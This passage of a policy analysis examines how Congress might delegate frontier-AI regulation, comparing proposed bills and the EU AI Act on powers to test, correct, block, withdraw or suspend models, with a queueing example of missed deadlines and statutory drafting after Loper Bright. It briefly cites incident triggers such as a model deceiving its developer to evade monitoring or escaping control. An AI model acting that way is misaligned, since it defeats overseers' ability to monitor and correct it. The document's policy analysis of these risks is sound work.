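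The result depends on knowledge that is worth more inside the job than outside it, such as how an agency's records work. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge that the labour market itself rewards skills that people can take elsewhere. Much of an AI evaluator's skill is transferable, so even a slacker has a reason to learn it in government and then take a job with a developer. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that agencies need quite different personnel policies depending on whether private employers value what agency staff learn. For an AI regulator, discretion is probably more useful for keeping experts than for creating them. CAISI has attracted evaluators although it lacks legal powers, but its evaluators do have a say in how to test models.

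### Limits of the model

The model assumes that the same shock applies to every policy, so an official who understands it for one policy understands it for all of them. In practice, an expert on testing AI models may have little idea how a licensing system would work out. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly many results in this literature depend on the assumption of a shared shock. More uncertainty generally favours more delegation, but Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that this rule can fail when the world can take only a limited number of forms, and that a legislature may then prefer an amateur to an expert.

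Congress also can't observe d. Suppose an agency's goals are equally likely to match those of Congress or to differ by 4. The average difference is 2, but the average of the squares, 0 and 16, is 8. With r = 1 the loss is 9, no better than under the fixed rule, whereas the loss with an agency known to differ by exactly 2 would be only 5. The agency's goals can also change after the law passes, because a later president may appoint different people.

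Experts can make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of consulting more of them. If sixteen evaluators each produce an estimate with an error variance of 4, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a variance of 0.25. If half of each evaluator's variance comes from a mistake they all share, such as trusting the same flawed benchmark, the variance of the average is 2.125, and hiring more evaluators who share that mistake can't reduce it below 2. A regulator therefore gains more from adding a different testing method than from adding another evaluator who uses the same one.

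Dickinson warns in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that an agency short of expertise may also depend on the regulated companies for information. In the model, suppose a developer's data mislead honest officials by 2, in the same direction as their own difference of 1. The result is off by 3 on average and the loss is 9 + 1 = 10, so delegation is no longer worthwhile.

Dickinson goes further and doubts that legislators or regulators can ever know enough to write good rules for a fast-moving technology. On this view, r is always close to σ², and it is better to rely on general laws and the courts. This is a good argument against rules based on predictions about AI's future, but a weaker one against testing, since an evaluator can find out what a model does today without forecasting what next year's will do. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, draw the opposite conclusion from the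 same uncertainty and want governments to build expertise and information-gathering powers before anyone is sure which rules are needed. In the model, that would lower r before Congress had to decide how much to delegate.

Even a fixed rule depends partly on the agency's competence, because somebody has to carry it out. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, find that officials in low-capacity bureaucracies have less incentive to comply with legislation, and that the standard principles of delegation then no longer hold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026) argues that when agencies can't run the programmes Congress creates, laws become "merely expressions of intent". A statute that names a test for frontier models will do little if nobody in government can tell whether a developer ran it properly. For an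 understaffed regulator, σ² therefore understates the loss from a fixed rule.

### Value choices and technical choices

The staff can't work out what result to aim for from their estimate of the shock, however good it is. In the model, Congress's preferred result is simply defined as zero. For AI, choosing that result means deciding, for example, how much risk of a disaster to accept in return for earlier medical advances. An evaluator may know far more than a voter about the size of the risk, but has no better claim to decide whether it is worth taking.

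One objection to expert rule is that it is undemocratic. The law professors David Schoenbrod and Marci Hamilton, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, accuse Congress of "leaving the hard policy choices to unelected and unaccountable agencies". Legislators may have a selfish reason to do this, because delegation can give politicians a degree of plausible deniability with voters, as Fox and Jordan show in *Delegation and accountability*.

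The usual reply is that Congress can fix the goals and delegate the means. Epstein and O'Halloran picture the decisions in a law as a pyramid. For Social Security, the choice of who receives benefits is at the top and when to post the cheques is at the bottom. They also point out that Congress makes some hard choices itself, writing detailed laws on taxes and the minimum wage. A ban on delegation does not guarantee that elected officials make the decisions. Congress put precise numbers into the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, but largely let the industries supply them.

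The reply is sound, but goals and means are hard to separate in the middle of the pyramid. One example is a test of whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. A stricter pass mark will hold back more harmless models but let fewer dangerous ones through. Choosing the mark, which looks like technical work, therefore means deciding how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid the other. The people choosing it may be Gailmard and Patty's zealots, who have strong views of their own.

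Congress can't set that mark for a test that doesn't exist yet, but it can say which mistake is worse and whether the developer or the government must prove its case. It can also require the agency to publish the trade-off behind each mark. If the statute requires only "safe" AI, the staff will choose the goal as well as the means. The table applies this division to the main decisions in a law on frontier models.

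| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms the law covers | Congress | This is a choice of values, and it stops the agency from widening its own job. |
| Whether it is worse to delay a safe model or release a dangerous one | Congress | Technical knowledge can't settle it. |
| Which kinds of developer have duties | Congress | Leaving it to the agency invites delay, as with the cyber incident reporting rule. |
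| Whether officials may block a release, and the largest penalty | Congress | A later administration with different goals will inherit the power. |
| Basic duties to report incidents and keep records | Congress | They go out of date slowly. |
| The computation threshold for a frontier model | Agency, within statutory limits | The right number changes quickly, and Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. |
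| Which evaluations to run, and how | Agency | New models make old tests obsolete, and judging a test takes expertise. |
| The pass mark for an evaluation | Agency, following Congress's ranking of the two mistakes | It mixes values with evidence, so the agency should publish its reasons. |
| Whether a particular model's safeguards are good enough | Agency, with a right of appeal | The evidence doesn't exist until someone has built and tested the model. |
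| The questions on an incident report | Agency | Staff learn from each incident what they should have asked. |

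## Choosing the regulator's powers

The most disputed of Congress's decisions is what officials may do to a developer whose model worries them. From weakest to strongest, the possible powers are to demand information, inspect and test a model, order the developer to correct a fault, block a release, withdraw a model that people already use, and act in an emergency before all the evidence has been collected. Stronger powers let a regulator prevent more harm, but mistakes and misuse also do more damage, and staff have less time to get the decision right.

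The American proposals of 2026 differ in how much power they would give a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework in June. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in a House committee. In November Trahan revised the bill without Republican support, and Amodei published a new plan. That month three House members also released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, already holds most of the powers in these proposals and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since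 2 August 2026.

### Demanding information

A regulator that can demand information may learn of a danger that a company would rather not disclose. It can't remove the danger with this power alone, but it can warn other developers about it and decide whether to use a stronger power.

The most detailed scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it), loss of control, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, and catastrophic harm. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of these four triggers require no harm. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report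 on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would limit incident reports to deployed models, which would leave a serious gap. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

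A small office of lawyers and analysts can handle most of this work, but it needs someone with technical expertise who knows what to ask and notices what a company has left out. The usual complaint is about trade secrets. One critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft could put them at risk. The FRONTIER Act lets companies black out sensitive passages in what they publish, but the regulator receives the full text.

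Someone also has to check the redactions. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that OpenAI's blueprint lets the developer decide what to withhold. The audit does not solve this, because it tests whether the company followed its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal or state officials could challenge a redaction in an evaluator's report and get a ruling within 30 days.

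New federal reporting duties can also displace existing state ones. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill's pre-emption clause targets closely related state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause has no separate start date, so it would seem to apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a similar risk, that Congress would displace working state laws before the federal system could replace them. Drafters could avoid this gap by starting pre-emption only when the federal duties begin.

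### Inspecting and testing

Testing can reveal what a developer has missed or hidden. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release, but only once CAISI has enough experts and equipment.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, private evaluators licensed by the government would examine only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would be in charge and could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or follow up on an incident. But the bill does not give the under secretary a team of government testers, so an under secretary who doubted one private evaluation would have to order another.

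Khan questions whether this arrangement is necessary. Private assessors make sense when officials have too many assessments to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not be paid by the developers, and they could work more closely with classified information. They may still find that information hard to use, because they would need security clearances and other agencies would have to share it.

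Anthropic would require at least one independent evaluator to review a developer's tests and risk reports. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further and calls for evaluators inside the laboratories. Under the AI Act, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

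This rung needs the scarcest staff, and the regulator could lend its authority to the industry's own tests. OpenAI asks CAISI to work with developers on measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan accepts that much of the expertise is inside the companies, but warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. But there is still no accepted way to measure either self-improvement or loss of control.

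### Ordering corrections

Most faults that testers find will be ordinary, such as a safeguard that works nine times in ten. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend a repair, and the developer would decide whether to make it, then publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. Khan thinks this makes a mandatory evaluation closer to advice. Publicity may be enough when a fault embarrasses the company, but a fault that is expensive to repair and hard to explain to the public could remain for a long time.

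The July FRONTIER Act has a stricter timetable but a similar gap. After an evaluator recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the evaluator then has a week to judge whether that is enough. A developer that fails to reply can be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not clearly penalize one that replies on time and declines the advice. Officials could then issue an emergency order only if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. A safeguard that fails one time in ten might not meet that test until it was too late.

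Trahan's November revision would add correction orders and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The orders may be the most useful change in any of the bills, because they would let officials act on a serious fault that is not yet an emergency. The Commission can similarly ask a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

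To write a good correction order, an agency needs engineers who know which repairs work. Officials who prescribe a technique may lock in a bad one, and the developer can blame them when it fails. An order is usually safer if it specifies a result, such as how often a safeguard must resist a given kind of attack, and lets the developer choose the method.

They also need to know how safe a model must be. The FRONTIER Act's standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that standard is largely a value judgment, which the bill would leave to a private company.

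### Delaying or blocking a release

Khan observes that fines and lawsuits cannot undo a biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system, and that publishing an evaluator's warning does not stop the developer from releasing the model. The main argument for a power to block releases is that it works before the harm occurs.

OpenAI would not give CAISI that power, but Anthropic would give it to the government under a framework that Amodei published with his June essay. The framework applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

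The FRONTIER Act's computation threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's, and its "large developer" category requires both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could meet Anthropic's definition but escape the bill's heavier duties. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods made a model below 10²⁶ operations dangerous, the regulator would need Congress to change the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope, which would include details like these, can hold up a law.

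A requirement to get approval before release doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. Developers may use their strongest models internally for months, to write software or help design the next model, and such a model can still escape or attack other systems. Amodei's November plan would therefore let the government intervene earlier, by blocking risky training, and would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. The EU's AI Act is weak here because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

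The power to block releases is also the one through which politics can do the most harm. An official who sets release dates controls much of a company's income, and could use that power to extract a favour or punish a critic. A slow or understaffed regulator can do similar damage unintentionally, so most proposals for mandatory testing need a deadline for the regulator's decision.

### When the regulator misses its deadline

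Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed the statutory deadline for evaluating it, even if the delay was due to a shortage of staff or hardware. Khan objects that the system then "binds least when capacity is thinnest", since more models would be released without a completed evaluation when the regulator is busiest.

A worked example shows how large the effect can be. The numbers are invented, although the deadline is close to the 30-day window in Trump's June order, which Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes. Suppose that:

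- five developers submit 26 models or major upgrades a year between them, at random times;
- each evaluation takes four people four weeks, or 16 staff-weeks;
- the regulator has 12 evaluators, enough for three teams;
- the deadline is four weeks, after which an untested model goes on sale and the staff turn to the next one.

The year's work comes to 26 × 16 = 416 staff-weeks. Leaving holidays aside, 12 people can supply 624, which is 50% more than the work requires. But an evaluation takes the whole four weeks, so a team has to start on the day a model arrives. If all three teams are busy that day, the model will pass untested.

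Telephone engineers know this problem well. In an exchange with three lines, a fourth caller gets the engaged tone, and the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang found a formula for how often that happens. Let *a* be the average number of models that would be under test if a team were always free. A model arrives every two weeks on average and takes four weeks to test, so *a* = 2. With *c* teams, the share of models that arrive when every team is busy is

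(aᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!).

With three teams, this is 1.33 ÷ (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33), or 21%. Between five and six models a year go untested, although each team works only about half the time.

If releases double to 52 a year, *a* rises to 4 and the untested share to 45%, or 23 models, more than four times as many as before. If four evaluators leave for better-paid jobs while releases stay at 26, two teams remain and 40% of models pass untested. To bring the number of untested models below one a year, the regulator would need five teams, or 20 evaluators. They would spend less than two-fifths of their time on these evaluations and could use the rest to develop better tests. If three teams could finish each evaluation in two weeks, at most 6% of models would pass untested.

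The problem is probably worse in practice, because developers often release models close together in response to a rival. Automatic release also gives a developer that fears a bad result a reason to submit its model when the regulator is busy.

Khan suggests either funding the regulator to match its workload or changing what happens after a missed deadline, for example by allowing a time-limited extension. To compare the alternatives, suppose eight models arrive in the same week and the regulator still has three teams. It can finish three evaluations by week 4, three more by week 8 and the last two by week 12.

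| Rule after a missed deadline | Models that reach the public untested | Longest wait for public release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | 5 | 4 weeks | The busiest periods get the least testing. |
| One four-week extension | 2 | 8 weeks | A long backlog still defeats it. |
| No release until tested | 0 | 12 weeks | Understaffing can halt the industry. |
| Release to vetted users until tested | 0 | 12 weeks | Vetted users can still misuse a model or lose control of it. |

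The apparently safest rule, holding every model until it has been tested, depends on the regulator keeping up with releases. Three teams could test only 39 of the 52 models released each year, so the backlog would grow by 13 a year. By the end of the first year, a new model would wait about four months for testing to begin. Under this rule, Congress could close down the industry, perhaps unintentionally, by cutting the regulator's budget.

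The best rule is probably one short extension, followed by release to vetted users while testing continues. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the administration made a similar request in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The regulator should also have to publish every missed deadline, so that Congress can see when the agency lacks staff. OpenAI's own blueprint proposes banning unevaluated frontier models from government systems, which would give developers that want federal customers another reason to wait for their evaluation results.

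### Withdrawing a released model

Some dangers appear only after release, when millions of people try things the testers didn't think of. A regulator that can withdraw a model doesn't have to find every fault in advance, so it can be less cautious about approving releases. Khan describes Anthropic's framework as letting the government reverse deployments as well as block them. The Commission can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

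Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, since the developer can switch it off, but it hardly works at all for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Khan notes that the developer of such a model can't observe incidents once the weights are released. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not apply to a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. Releasing an open-weight model is in practice irreversible, which strengthens the case for testing it first.

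Withdrawing a model can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as hospitals, programmers and small firms that have built their work around it. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology firm, sued in federal court over the June export controls on Anthropic's models, and lawmakers in both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The Commerce Department rescinded them at the end of the month but, as Tech Policy Press reports, reserved the right to reconsider. A regulator therefore needs to know who depends on a model before withdrawing it, and should consider whether blocking one dangerous function would be enough.

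### Acting in an emergency

An emergency power lets officials stop a model before they have a full case. The July FRONTIER Act would give this power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

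The secretary could first issue a provisional order, without a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The order would lapse a week after that decision or 45 days after it began, whichever came first. So a developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could wait 37 days for the order to end or be replaced by a final order. Until there was a final order, the courts could hear only constitutional claims.

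A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts. At a hearing, the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. It must also tell Congress about every order within three days.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, which a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in in less than five hours. Prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations are a stronger deterrent, because executives can't pass them on to shareholders. By comparison, the Commission can fine a developer with that revenue up to $600 million, or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

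An order to stop is useless if the company can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says that under any such proposal, somebody has to know what evidence justifies a shutdown, who may order it and whether anyone has tried the procedure.

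Using emergency powers requires technical staff who are on call at all hours and have access to classified intelligence and to people inside the companies. This makes the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay more serious, because during those months the commerce secretary could halt a model but would have little of the testing system that could show whether the halt was justified.

| Design | Who tests | Strongest power | Main gap or condition |
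|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | Recommending repairs, with findings made public | The developer may release the model anyway. |
| Anthropic, June | At least one independent evaluator | Blocking or reversing a release | It covers four named risks and large developers only. |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private evaluators | Suspending development, release or internal use | Officials must find an imminent catastrophe, and have little power over lesser faults. |
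| Trahan's revision, November | A new federal evaluation system | Blocking dangerous models | It adds correction orders for lesser faults. |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | A new federal evaluation system | Emergency halt | Most other measures start 18 months later. |
| Amodei's plan, November | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | Blocking risky training | It would not impose a general pause. |
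| EU AI Act, since August | The Commission or experts it appoints | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. |

### The case against blocking powers

OpenAI objects to a "single institutional gatekeeper". It wants several sources of expertise, and wants developers to improve their models through repeated releases. If the regulator could block each release, a mistake by one office would delay everyone, and companies might combine their changes into fewer, larger releases that are harder to test. Khan criticises the rest of OpenAI's design but accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim.

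Blocking a model can also keep a useful tool from people who need it. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and browser. Whoever finds such weaknesses first has an advantage, so if officials delay an American model for three months while a foreign or open-weight model reaches the same ability, the delay may help attackers more than defenders.

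A regulator needs a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones before it can block a model for good reasons. No accepted test exists for loss of control. Officials who can block models but have only weak evidence may block too many because they fear blame for a disaster, or none because they fear a lawsuit.

The objection about political abuse rests on recent experience. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's current arrangement "de facto" licensing. The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. But this experience also supports a statute, because the administration held up models in June without one, although its order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times'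 *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Supporters of blocking powers propose safeguards. Anthropic would limit the power to four risks, and suggests that governments could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and testing improve. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, ends each order automatically and forbids a second provisional order unless the facts have changed. An order can be limited to certain users or uses, so officials could keep a model from the public while security teams went on using it. The bill also bars any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through its emergency procedure. That would limit the approach the administration took in June but might not rule it out, because a future administration could say that an export order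 was about competition with China.

These safeguards address how long the power lasts and what it covers better than they address who holds it. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary has to consult the under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. One political appointee could therefore use a provisional order to stop a company's main product for up to 45 days, against the judgement of the government's own experts, and the company would have almost no access to a court. Congress could keep the speed and reduce the danger by letting the secretary act alone for the first week and requiring the under secretary's written agreement for anything longer.

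## Writing discretion into law so that courts uphold it

A regulator's powers depend on the words that grant them, because a developer can ask a federal court to set aside a decision it dislikes. Suppose Congress told a new agency only to "ensure that advanced AI is safe", and the agency relied on those words to hold back a model. The developer could argue that the statute, properly read, doesn't allow this, that Congress would have spoken plainly if it had meant to hand over so important a power, and that Congress may not delegate a decision with so little guidance. Supreme Court rulings since 2022 have made the first two arguments much stronger. The third still rarely succeeds, but a careful drafter has to plan for it too.

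### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, fisheries officials had required owners of herring boats to pay for the monitors they carried, although the statute expressly authorised industry funding only for three other programmes. A lower court upheld the requirement under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Even an unclear statute has one best reading, and courts must reject an agency's reading if it differs.

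The decision still leaves agencies some discretion. Judges must defer to an agency on facts and policy unless it has acted arbitrarily. A court may also find that the best reading of a statute leaves a choice to the agency. Congress can leave such a choice by having the agency define a term, letting it fill in the details of a scheme, or setting the agency's limits with a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

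One of the Court's examples is close to what an AI law would need. Nuclear operators must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and under the statute the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that term by regulation. A judge can check that the Commission stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, but should not write the definition for it. Congress could likewise have the AI regulator define what counts as a "critical safety incident" at an AI company. If the statute left out that delegation, judges would have the last say on the definition.

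Flexible words are a less certain way to grant discretion than naming the official who decides and the question that official has to answer. The law professor Chris Walker considers the Court's passage on delegation the most important in the opinion, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. But the post finds that the cases cited in that passage offer less guidance than readers had hoped.

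When a statute is unclear, judges may still find the agency's reading of it persuasive, especially if that reading rests on facts the agency knows well. A regulator with good evaluators is therefore likely to win some cases that an understaffed one would lose.

### Powers too important to leave to inference

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency used that phrase to justify shifting electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that the phrase was too vague to support a change on that scale. In another case that year, the Court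 held that a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not let officials impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. An AI agency instructed only to ensure safety would face the same objection.

The Supreme Court considered the major questions doctrine again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the law did not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others relied partly on the doctrine, while the other three, led by Justice Elena Kagan, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The doctrine therefore did not command a majority, but this is little help to drafters, because the law's vague wording was insufficient under both approaches.

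In the opinion, Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws, which would matter to an AI regulator that tried to stretch its emergency powers. He also described how Congress normally delegates the power to set tariffs. It names the power, caps the rate, often limits how long the tariff can last, and requires steps such as an investigation and a public hearing. One statute allows a temporary surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days. The same pattern would suit a power to suspend an AI model.

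Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that requiring models to be approved before release would raise a major question. They note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for defence. Mark and Scher think a court would be unlikely to read that law as authorising a licensing system. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that even an agency's definition of "frontier AI" might count as a major question in some settings.

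A court must be able to see that a measure falls within the agency's authority, even if Congress didn't foresee that particular measure. Drafters should choose their verbs carefully. A statute that lets an official "require testing of, order the correction of, delay or withdraw" a model leaves much less to argue about than one that says "regulate". The Court did not find a power to tax in the 1977 law, even though that law contained nine verbs.

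The tariff ruling doesn't settle whether the government could repeat the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations. An export ban would probably be harder for a developer to defeat in court than a tariff.

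### How much guidance Congress must give

A statute letting an official "block any AI model for any reason" would be clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, but it would face a challenge under the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to give away its power to make law. To satisfy that doctrine, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down legislation on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. One provision let the president ban certain shipments of petroleum without saying when or why he should. The other let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries with little guidance beyond the goal of improving the economy. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

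The comment concerns a challenge to the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for the fund, and the challengers objected that Congress had set no cap on the amount. The Supreme Court (2025) upheld the law. Judges look for a general policy and for boundaries on the agency's power, and they expect more guidance when the power is greater. The boundaries need not be numbers, and a numerical cap can be too high to limit anything, as a cap of $5 trillion would be. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount, which sets a maximum as well as a minimum. Similarly, someone asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions if they ordered 500 pizzas.

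The statute also shows how a definition can change with technology. It describes the service that everyone should have as an "evolving level" that the FCC resets from time to time. Congress fixed the criteria that the FCC must consider each time: whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, whether most residential customers already buy it, whether companies are deploying it in public networks, and whether it is affordable.

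An AI regulator should not count on the doctrine staying lax. According to another Notice & Comment post, all three main opinions in the case stressed that guidance should be in proportion to the power granted and that judges should read a phrase in its statutory context. Lower courts may build on both points. A power to stop the sale of a leading model therefore needs tighter criteria than a power to collect reports.

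The Court also rejected the challengers' objection to the role of a private company, owned by an association of carriers, that helps to calculate the payments. The company sends its figures to the FCC, which approves them. The licensed private evaluators in the FRONTIER Act would be on firmer legal ground if they likewise reported their findings and left a public official to decide whether a model was safe enough.

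### A computation threshold drafted three ways

Most laws on frontier models begin with a training-computation threshold. Congress could write one as a fixed number:

> A frontier model is an AI model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

This version is the safest in court. The agency only has to interpret details of how to count computation, such as whether to include computation spent on producing training data. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply by estimating their training computation. It also says that several legal challenges that can defeat an agency's definition don't work against a statute.

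But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market exceeded 10²⁶ operations when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023. The first to exceed it, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

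The threshold can also become too high. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030, a sixteenth of the threshold. The law would cover 200 models, many unremarkable by then, and miss new models with the abilities that worried Congress in 2026. How much this matters depends on the danger. Instructions for a biological weapon don't become safer because other models have improved, but better defences may have made an old hacking tool harmless.

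California's legislature tried to solve this problem in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded more and more models as computation became cheaper.

Congress could avoid numbers altogether:

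> A frontier model is an AI model trained using enough computation to pose a serious risk to public safety.

Words like "enough" and "serious" would never look out of date, but they would leave the regulator weak. The law would not say who decides what they mean, so after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide. Two courts might disagree, and the regulator could wait years for a final answer. Developers planning a training run could not tell whether the law covered it. LawAI expects such uncertainty to make some companies do more than the law requires and others break it by accident. Judges are also reluctant to let the government punish anyone under a law that gave no fair warning.

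Adding "as determined by the Under Secretary" would turn the sentence into a delegation and remove much of the problem under *Loper Bright*. But the clause would still have no firm boundaries, and it would determine who was subject to every other power in the law.

The remaining approach is to delegate the number expressly, with criteria and limits:

> (a) A frontier model is an AI model trained using more computing operations than the threshold.
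>
> (b) The threshold is 10²⁶ operations until the Under Secretary changes it by rule.
>
> (c) The Under Secretary shall review the threshold every year, and may raise or lower it so that it covers models reasonably likely to create a catastrophic risk and, as far as practicable, no others.
>
> (d) The Under Secretary shall consider the results of evaluations, changes in the computation needed to reach a given ability, and the number and size of the developers affected.
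>
> (e) The threshold shall not be lower than 10²⁴ or higher than 10²⁸ operations.
>
> (f) The power to change the threshold ends five years after this Act becomes law. The threshold then in force shall continue.

Paragraph (b) lets the law work from its first day, unlike the cyber incident reporting law. SB 1047 had a similar safeguard, keeping its original number in force until a state agency adopted a new one.

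Paragraphs (c) to (e) supply the policy and the boundaries that judges look for, much as the telecommunications statute did. A developer could still argue that a particular change was arbitrary. Under the test from a 1983 case about automatic seat belts and airbags, an agency loses if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. If the under secretary lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, the safest defence would be evaluations showing dangerous abilities in models between the old and new thresholds, and these would have to be carried out before the lawsuit began.

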